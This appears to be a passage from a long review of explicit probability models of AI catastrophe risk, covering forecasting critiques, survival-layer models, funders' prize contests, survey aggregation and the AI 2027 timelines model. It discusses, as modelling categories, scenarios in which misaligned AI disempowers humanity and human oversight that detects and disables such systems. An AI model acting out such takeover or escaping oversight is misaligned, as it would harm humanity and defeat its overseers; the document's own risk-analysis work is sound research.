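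The logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty for 0% is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right probability should report the average, about 0.5%. That is the right number for a bet, but readers couldn't tell from it that the forecaster thought the risk might well be negligible.

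They suspect other upward biases too. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the tournament did, might make the bias worse in future, because everyone can now start from the published medians.

### An objection to policy, not to research

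Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy. They argue that a government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a probability estimate nobody can explain isn't a justification. If a government banned open releases of AI models, for instance, the companies and users who lost out could reasonably ask why. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They don't object to forecasters publishing estimates, but they want them to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

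Most people who build explicit risk models would agree with much of this charge. A model can help two researchers find out why they disagree even if it is a poor basis for a law.

Probability estimates cause trouble when people repeat them without the reasoning behind them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers take only a vague fear from them.

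A reader commenting on the essay raised a separate difficulty. The chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is lower if you assume that people will try to deflect it. If you were sure they would succeed, the risk would be about zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. For asteroids, you can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business. An estimate of AI risk therefore already includes a guess about how people will respond to the risk, and a government can't use it to tell what its own action would achieve.

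### Replies from people who use numbers

In the comments on the essay, Aryeh Englander, one of MTAIR's leaders, was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable. But he didn't see how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger is negligible, and Englander asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the danger is high.

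Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they look harder for reasons estimates might be too high than for reasons they might be too low. This is a principle about government, and someone who thinks a state's first duty is to prevent disasters could reject it without disagreeing with them about AI.

Defenders of forecasting also say that numbers make people accountable. Anyone who calls a policy "likely to increase" a risk is making a forecast in words, and nobody can score it. If they had said 70%, others could ask what would change that number and see whether it moved. This argument is good for forecasts about the next few years but weaker for extinction by 2100, because people can watch that estimate move but can't find out whether it was right.

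Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more modest case for published estimates in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people in policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom state the probability they start from. On this view, a published set of estimates can be useful even if it is wrong, because it lets someone say that they are much more or much less worried than the experts and explain what they think the experts missed. He compares it to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have kept since the 1960s.

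Karger concedes to the critics that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low. He also says US intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts that research had found to be accurate, partly because of bureaucracy and partly because decision makers wanted the explanation behind a number. He thinks their wish for an explanation might be a good thing.

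But economists can compare expected inflation with actual inflation a year later. Nobody can check a reference estimate of extinction risk this way, so a wrong one could anchor the debate for decades. Karger's case is strongest if people treat the number as a starting point for argument, which is also how model builders want people to use theirs.

### The shape of the model

Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question round and asked how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

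1. **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so the probability of destruction is the chance that all four fail:

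P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail)

Someone with no idea who answers 50% at every step will get 6.25% from a four-step model but 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises, purely because of the number of steps. Soares worried about this effect, and titotal gives a case where it may have misled a professional. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages.

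In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favour any answer should assign doom a higher probability than the four-layer model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. He adds that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate: whether the model covers all the ways things could go, and what each available choice would lead to.

In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung argues that the direction of the error is predictable. Any list of routes to catastrophe or survival will leave some out, so listing routes to catastrophe tends to underestimate the risk, and listing routes to survival tends to overestimate it. For example, a list of survival routes might miss the possibility that many powerful AI systems have bad goals but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as oversight, but Dung points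 out that someone who pictures only humans overseeing AI won't allow for it.

Dung therefore suggests using one kind of model for a lower bound on the risk and the other for an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This is a useful check, but the bounds are reliable only if the probabilities for the listed routes are about right. For example, someone who is far too optimistic about bans and oversight will get an "upper bound" below the true risk.

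The choice of structure also affects who bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues say openly that their framing puts it on people who doubt the risk, who now have to explain how humanity will survive. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. This difference in framing may help with finding cruxes. A sceptic who has only criticised Carlsmith's premises would have to say which of the four layers they are relying on, and two sceptics might discover that they are relying on different ones.

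### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn addresses the complaint that one number hides ignorance. He proposes replacing the number with three, which add up to 1:

- C, the strength of the evidence that there will be a catastrophe
- N, the strength of the evidence that there won't be one
- I, ignorance, which is everything left over

In evidence theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1970s, C is the Belief in a catastrophe and C + I is its Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn's half-seen die shows one star and two blanks, so the Belief in a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and I is 3/6. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6.

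This differs from ordinary probability because evidence for one side needn't reduce the other. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives you 80% Belief in his guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, you have learned nothing.

To get back to a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N). He applies this to the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose median estimates of the risk began at 0.1% and 25%, and shows that they could in theory have the same Belief:

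| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (C), or Belief | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Evidence against (N) | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance (I) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility (C + I) | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability, C/(C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |

If these numbers were right, the two groups would agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is. They would disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows, so more arguments for danger would not address their dispute.

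Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, though, and Lohn doesn't think they describe the real people. He expects the groups' Beliefs to differ, given the arguments each found persuasive.

The 250-fold gap in the table also depends on how you turn the triplets into probabilities. Lohn's formula gives the concerned group 25% from two tiny amounts of evidence in a ratio of one to three. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It gives about 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, a twofold gap.

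Lohn is frank about the limits of his proposal. One is that there are several ways to combine two experts' answers. He imagines experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

| What the rest of their certainty means | Method | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

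Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left. Lohn calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming, and notes that some cases lead to paradoxes. He acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have much less practice estimating them than probabilities. High Plausibility might also alarm governments into stronger action, although it can come entirely from ignorance.

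Lohn's proposal therefore addresses hidden ignorance better than it addresses laundering in general, because an expert has to guess two numbers instead of one and then put them through a less familiar procedure. Its most useful part needs no arithmetic. He wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

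### Do cruxes have the same weakness?

Researchers calculate a ranked list of cruxes from the same kind of guesses as a probability of doom, though the list sounds less presumptuous. The value of information (VOI) of a question c depends on P(c), P(U) and P(U | c). P(c) is often a forecast about an AI milestone, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people can make well and learn to make better. P(U) and P(U | c) are guesses about extinction.

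Small changes in those guesses can change the score a lot. For example, the sceptic who put the risk at 1% would raise it to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened. That question removed about 9.5% of the sceptic's uncertainty, which would be a higher score than that of any question the superforecasters rated. If the sceptic had said 2% instead, the score would be 1.9%. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of extinction from a 3.37% chance, and the survey of college graduates suggests that the wording of a question can shift estimates by far more than that.

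The method of averaging matters too. McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by the average of individual VOI scores, but they warn in a footnote that the group's average change in risk estimate can "tell a quite different story".

Some models do tolerate very rough numbers. In *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random errors to Bayesian networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. Even at the lowest noise level, about a third of the altered probabilities had odds off by more than a factor of ten, yet the diagnoses got only modestly worse. One reason is that a patient's symptoms and test results usually make the answer nearly certain, so the errors have little effect. Another is that errors in opposite directions cancel out over many patients. Neither reason applies to AI catastrophe, where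 the evidence is thin and there is only one case.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) also describes a counterexample from medicine, an initial study of Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. An expert's original probabilities gave the best diagnoses, and adding noise to the probabilities made the diagnoses worse. The researchers concluded that the numbers were crucial, at least for that network.

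*Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes networks that drop the numbers and keep only the direction of each influence, so an arrow shows whether one event makes another more or less likely. This is enough to rank some outcomes, but not to show which of two influences is stronger. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012) describes another limitation. If an influence is positive in some situations and negative in others, its sign is ambiguous, and the conclusions that depend on it usually are too.

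A warning shot is evidence of danger, but it also spurs people to act, so a network with only plus and minus signs can't show whether those who survive one should be more or less worried. For that, you need at least a rough estimate of how large each effect is. You need the same kind of estimate to tell whether a link in MTAIR's map is a crux.

The findings of the projects described so far depend on numbers to very different degrees:

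| Finding | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Strict confinement could stop an AI from learning human values | Reasoning about the fault tree |
| Herrington's group had assumed that a dangerous AI would intend harm | Listing every case |
| Carlsmith and Soares disagree about society's competence | Conversation |
| Experts bring up different topics from popular forecasting questions | Counting questions |
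| Very fast economic growth would worry Vincent and reassure Stella | The direction of each update |
| Superforecasters differ from Carlsmith most about premise 5 | Large gaps between probabilities |
| Interview questions are nine times as informative as popular ones | The sizes of small updates |
| The best crux would narrow a disagreement by about 5% | The sizes of small updates |

In the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues sorted the questions from their interviews by topic and compared them with questions on forecasting sites. Alignment made up 20% of the interview questions and 12% of those on forecasting sites, while harms caused by AI made up 20% and 7%. This result would hold even if every probability in the study were worthless, although it describes a group of mostly worried experts.

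The broad differences in worldview would also remain. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes them entirely in words. It lists disagreements about the pace of change, how much the world can withstand, and how well people can coordinate and regulate AI.

Findings that rest on large gaps between estimates need numbers, but the numbers don't have to be accurate. The engineer who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave premise 4 a 10% chance, and Lifland gave it 90%. If the engineer's figure should have been 30%, premise 4 would still be their biggest disagreement by a wide margin. The superforecasters gave premise 5 a 5% chance, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Tripling their figure to 15% would still leave premise 5 as the largest disagreement, though only just ahead of premise 4.

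The ninefold advantage and the 5% narrowing are more vulnerable to this charge. The interview questions are probably better than the popular ones, since most of them beat every popular question, but the "nine times" figure depends on small differences between very small probabilities. Quoting it without its source would be the kind of laundering Narayanan and Kapoor describe, even though the figure is about cruxes rather than the probability of doom.

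## Prize contests meant to move funders' estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't apply to private decision makers such as charitable funds. In 2022 and 2023, two funds published their estimates of AI risk and offered prizes for analysis that would change their minds. Anyone could enter an explicit model, so the contests came close to testing whether such a model can change a decision.

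### The Future Fund's thresholds

The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. When it announced the AI Worldview Prize in September 2022, the fund's team wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgments that outsiders hadn't examined enough. The team wanted to find out quickly if it was wrong, because that would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". Entrants had three months to change any of the estimates below. The team used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that could do any human job cheaply.

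| Question | Estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The fund offered $500,000 for moving an estimate to a threshold, and $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference or critique on one of the questions, even if it moved no estimate to a threshold. Superforecasters could award a prize of their own if they thought the fund had wrongly withheld one.

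The team set the thresholds far from its estimates because large changes would have much clearer consequences for its work. This suggests that the fund would have made fairly similar grants whether it thought the risk was 8% or 30%, and so had little use for a precise estimate.

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's and didn't necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team at the fund. He called them fair betting odds and said they didn't come from detailed models with strong empirical support. For the 15%, however, he pointed to Carlsmith's argument. He found Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable", though the overall probability seemed perhaps a little low. He said he would probably change his mind if someone convinced him that the probabilities of the premises should be much higher or lower.

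One potential entrant complained, "I feel most stuck because I don't know what your cruxes are". Beckstead replied that it would help to explain how Carlsmith's probabilities should be different, or to propose another set of claims with probabilities that led to a conclusion. He was using the model as a list of points to argue about, as its builders hoped people would.

Views inside the fund may have differed widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked there, had reviewed Carlsmith's report and given probabilities for premises 2 to 6 that multiply to about 2%. An outsider who moved Beckstead's estimate that low would have earned $1.5 million. But the prize's question wasn't identical to the report's, and Aschenbrenner may have changed his mind since his review.

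FTX collapsed before the contest closed. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the team resigned on 10 November, less than seven weeks after announcing the prize. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees they could no longer support. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement saying that the winners were very unlikely to receive any money. Nobody found out whether an entry would have moved the fund's estimates, or whether its grants would have changed in response.

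### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later that month, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement so that entrants' work wouldn't go to waste. Open Philanthropy (2023) launched it in March with $225,000 for six essays. Entrants could address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

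The judges, an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff, had estimates ranging from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. There were no thresholds this time. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The rules also recognised essays that identified a crux and so showed what research to do next, so at least in principle an essay could win money without changing anyone's estimate.

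*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) gives the contest rules. When it was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for a broader panel of judges, arguing that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own views. Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink but answered that the contest was meant to change the thinking of Open Philanthropy's staff, which outside judges would find harder to represent. Staff judges were the right choice for testing whether an essay could change a funder's mind, but their choice of winners is weaker evidence that the winning essays were correct.

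*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning entries out of 135. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead. The other winners were David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates.

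Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 persuasion tournament. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, though the tournament involved very little explicit modelling.

The winning essays were generally sceptical of AI risk, so a reader asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy had become. Schukraft replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that Open Philanthropy had been looking for challenges, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical than the staff. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or identified a crux, as envisaged in the rules, but no answer appears under the announcement.

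An essay could win by moving the judges slightly more than its competitors did. Schukraft also said the judges liked some entries for their clear arguments, even though the judges rejected the conclusions. Before the contest, Open Philanthropy's lawyer said the organization planned to use the essays "to inform our future research and grantmaking". The winners' announcement doesn't mention any grant that changed as a result.

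### Distributions in place of single numbers

Bates, who posts as Froolow and has a background in health economics, won a third prize of $25,000 for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he had written for the Future Fund's contest. The essay takes most of its steps from Carlsmith but replaces the single probability at each step with a spread of answers.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Bates explains it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of an empty sky, so seeing one shouldn't surprise anyone. Bates argues that the average risk from AI can mislead in the same way when people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

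He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that someone invents AGI, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
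| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, the computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

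The products are often low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise that.

The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you convert each of the 5,000 results to odds, multiply them together, take the 5,000th root and convert the answer back to a probability. Bates cared more about the distribution than about this figure. He advised funders to prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and to spend much more on finding out which one we live in.

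Bates also found a possible crux: the experts were more worried than the whole group mainly because they thought a misaligned AGI was more likely to disempower humanity. He attributes almost all of the difference to this step. Using logarithms to split the ratio between the two products, as with Carlsmith's reviewers, gives the step 62%, still by far the largest share. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises also differed from him most on this step. The result is tentative because there were only 14 self-described experts, but it doesn't depend on how the simulated totals are averaged.

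### Which average?

The headline figure depends on whether the estimates are combined using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is √(1/99 × 1), or about 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9.1%.

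Suppose a bet pays $5 if the event happens and costs you $1 if it doesn't. You should expect to gain about 53 cents at 25.5% and lose about 45 cents at 9.1%, so the two averages lead to opposite decisions.

Several readers objected to Bates that if you think one of the experts is exactly right and have no idea which, the probability is 25.5%. The coin in Alexander's example determines a number of civilisations, whereas Bates was averaging figures that were already probabilities. If a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is 18%.

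The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making imperfect estimates of the same thing. In a comment on the winners' announcement, Jaime Sevilla wrote that the geometric mean has given the most accurate forecasts of complex events. But people could check how those events turned out.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low answers. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 25.5% to 25.0%, but the geometric mean falls from about 9% to 1%. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so Bates changed every 0% in his survey to 1%.

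Sevilla thought the bigger mistake was to treat people's answers to different steps as independent. Suppose one person gives 90% at each of six steps and another gives 30%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 26.6%. If you mix their answers at random, as Bates did, the average product is only 4.7%, because most runs combine some of the worried person's answers with some of the sceptic's. A real person, though, may be consistently worried or relaxed across the steps.

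Bates thought the correlations in his survey were too weak to change his conclusion. In reply to readers, he gave figures that make it possible to compare the effects of the two choices:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowers the result by a factor of less than two, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers it by a factor of six or more. The simulation itself hardly matters to the arithmetic mean. When the draws are independent, the average product equals the product of the average answers, and Bates got 9.7% by simply multiplying the six arithmetic means. (The averages in his survey table are geometric means of odds, which is why they multiply to 18.7%.)

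The answers of the same 42 people can give a risk of 1.6%, 9.6% or 17.3%, or 23.2% if you use their direct estimates. Bates left out the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The Future Fund would have paid $1.5 million to someone who moved its estimate below 3%, but it offered no threshold prize for moving it to 9.6%. Beckstead had defined his estimates as fair betting odds, so the arithmetic mean was probably the relevant one.

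The distribution of survey answers shows how much people disagree, but it doesn't show how likely we are to live in a safe world. Someone who answers 50% may think the outcome depends on chance events still to come, or may be torn between a world where alignment is easy and one where it is nearly impossible, and the survey recorded the same 50% for both.

### Looking for a grant that changed

Bates wrote that most safety work that was cost-effective before would still be cost-effective at his lower estimate of 1.6%, because the field was so young that plenty of good opportunities remained. By that reasoning, the overall estimate matters less to a funder than knowing which step to work on.

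Open Philanthropy's best-known model of AI timelines is the 2020 biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers. The report estimates when people could afford to train transformative AI, using biological comparisons such as the computation done by the brain and by evolution. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* says that the funder's views on timelines centred on this report and that mistaken beliefs of this kind "were in control of funding", but it presents this as a belief to check and invites corrections.

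The report can't explain why Open Philanthropy took up the subject, because the funder's list of its staff's key writings on AI begins with a 2015 report on the risks. It could still have influenced how much the funder spent later, or how urgently. Cotra was close to such decisions. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*, a short profile, lists earlier work on the expected returns to funding and on how to divide a budget between worldviews. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Cotra described trying to work out how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" would remove. By 2024 she was leading the funder's grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. She may well have used what she learned from building the model, but these sources don't name a grant that it changed.

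Beckstead made limited use of the report. He blended several intuitive models to get his 20% probability of AGI by 2043, and noted that Cotra's much deeper study of computing requirements had reached a conclusion similar to his own rough guess.

Neither contest seems to have led to a public, first-hand statement that a funder made, refused or resized a grant because of an explicit model. This is weak evidence that no such decision was made, because funders rarely explain individual grants in that much detail. An FTX Foundation employee commented on Bates's essay that the Future Fund already made considerable use of distributions in its unpublished cost-benefit estimates. Open Philanthropy could have provided better evidence with little effort by asking its judges for new estimates after the contest, since it had already published their starting ranges.

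## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has left a much fuller record of how explicit models affected its thinking than Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, which left little. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AI then kills almost everyone. The group also published a timelines model, which forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities. The model does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but its inputs and code were public, a critic criticized it in detail, and the group has since explained most of its changes of mind.

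### Measuring AI by the length of a task

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends a trend in "time horizons", a measure developed by METR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded at 80% of the tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. The method's central estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months.

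They also had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, while Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose a longer horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the programmers it timed were not the very best and were unfamiliar with the code.

The last major input was the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were similar. They thought doublings might get faster mainly because METR's data showed a recent speed-up and because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to need fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

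Whatever the shape, the model then moved the date earlier, on the assumption that better AI would speed up AI research. Both authors used Monte Carlo sampling, as MTAIR's team had planned to do, and got a median of 2027.

### Ten times the first doubling

The accelerating curve has an odd property, which titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out from the code. If the first doubling takes T months, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

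T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for all future doublings never exceeds 10T, ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028.

The table applies the formula to the two authors' thresholds, counting a year as 2,000 hours of work and leaving out the model's other adjustments. The last row starts from an imaginary AI that can only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds.

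| Start and threshold | Doublings needed | Months, if each takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Dividing the starting value by 60 billion delays the result by more than 13 years on the steady curve, but by only eight months on the accelerating one. A Reddit user had tried the same change in the full simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

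The 10% reduction in each doubling time matters far more than the starting point. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, and at 20% it would be 22.5 months. Yet the original model fixed the reduction at 10% in every accelerating run.

titotal, a computational physicist, accepted that a curve which eventually breaks down could still be a fair approximation for a few years, but thought that such an unusual one needed strong evidence. The recent speed-up in METR's data could be a one-off gain, or a switch to a faster but steady trend. Another of the authors' arguments, about companies releasing their models sooner after training, actually pointed the other way.

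METR's 11 data points were too few to settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and the two fit almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that all had some support from the data. Five reached Lifland's ten-year threshold, at dates from mid-2026 to 2035, and the sixth never reached it.

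The critique shows that the data couldn't determine which curve was right, but the early date didn't come only from the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a replacement, reports that setting all of Lifland's inputs to their medians gave January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. Both dates assume that AI speeds up AI research. When titotal removed that speedup from the original model's other method, Lifland's median became four years later.

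### Seven gaps

Lifland preferred this second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates. They agreed with Lifland about RE-Bench, but their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, while his was 2028. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 rate of progress. Adding the medians gives only a rough total.

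| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Handling large, complex code | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 18.3 | 12.3 |
| Running several projects at once | 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Learning company-specific skills | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
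| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 | 32.1 |

The largest disagreement was about how well AI would work without tests to check its results. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about the gap for long tasks, the only one that depends directly on METR's trend. Settling the argument about the curve would therefore have done little to narrow the difference between the two forecasts. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, an article about the FutureSearch forecasts, warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and both groups gave considerable weight to a long delay from some other cause.

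titotal thought the second method was worse than the first in many ways. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range that the fitted curve gave. The fit also assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, when matching the best humans took 1.5. If the assumed ceiling had been 1.4, AI would never have got there.

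### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He withdrew the argument about release dates and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. He also conceded that a graph the team had publicised, which others had described as AI 2027's prediction, didn't closely match the model's output.

Lifland agreed that the choice of formula for the accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He said that if progress accelerated only because of AI's help with research, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. He thought it impossible to test every part of such a model against data without leaving out important factors. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move his median much, but later added that it plausibly would.

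Lifland and titotal also disagreed about when a poorly supported model is worth publishing. Lifland thought his team's model was the best available and that publishing it let others correct it. titotal accepted rough models as an exercise but objected to presenting one as rigorous research. This repeated the laundering charge, and here titotal could point to particular lines of code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's work but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a reader who had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero in the published code because the curve looked suspicious. A bare forecast of 2027 would not have allowed that change.

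### Five years later, mostly without new data

Lifland had begun revising the model before titotal's critique appeared. In May 2025, using suggestions from Peter Johnson, he moved the median for the simpler method from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for the other method from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change in both cases was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning each improvement in software takes more research than the last.

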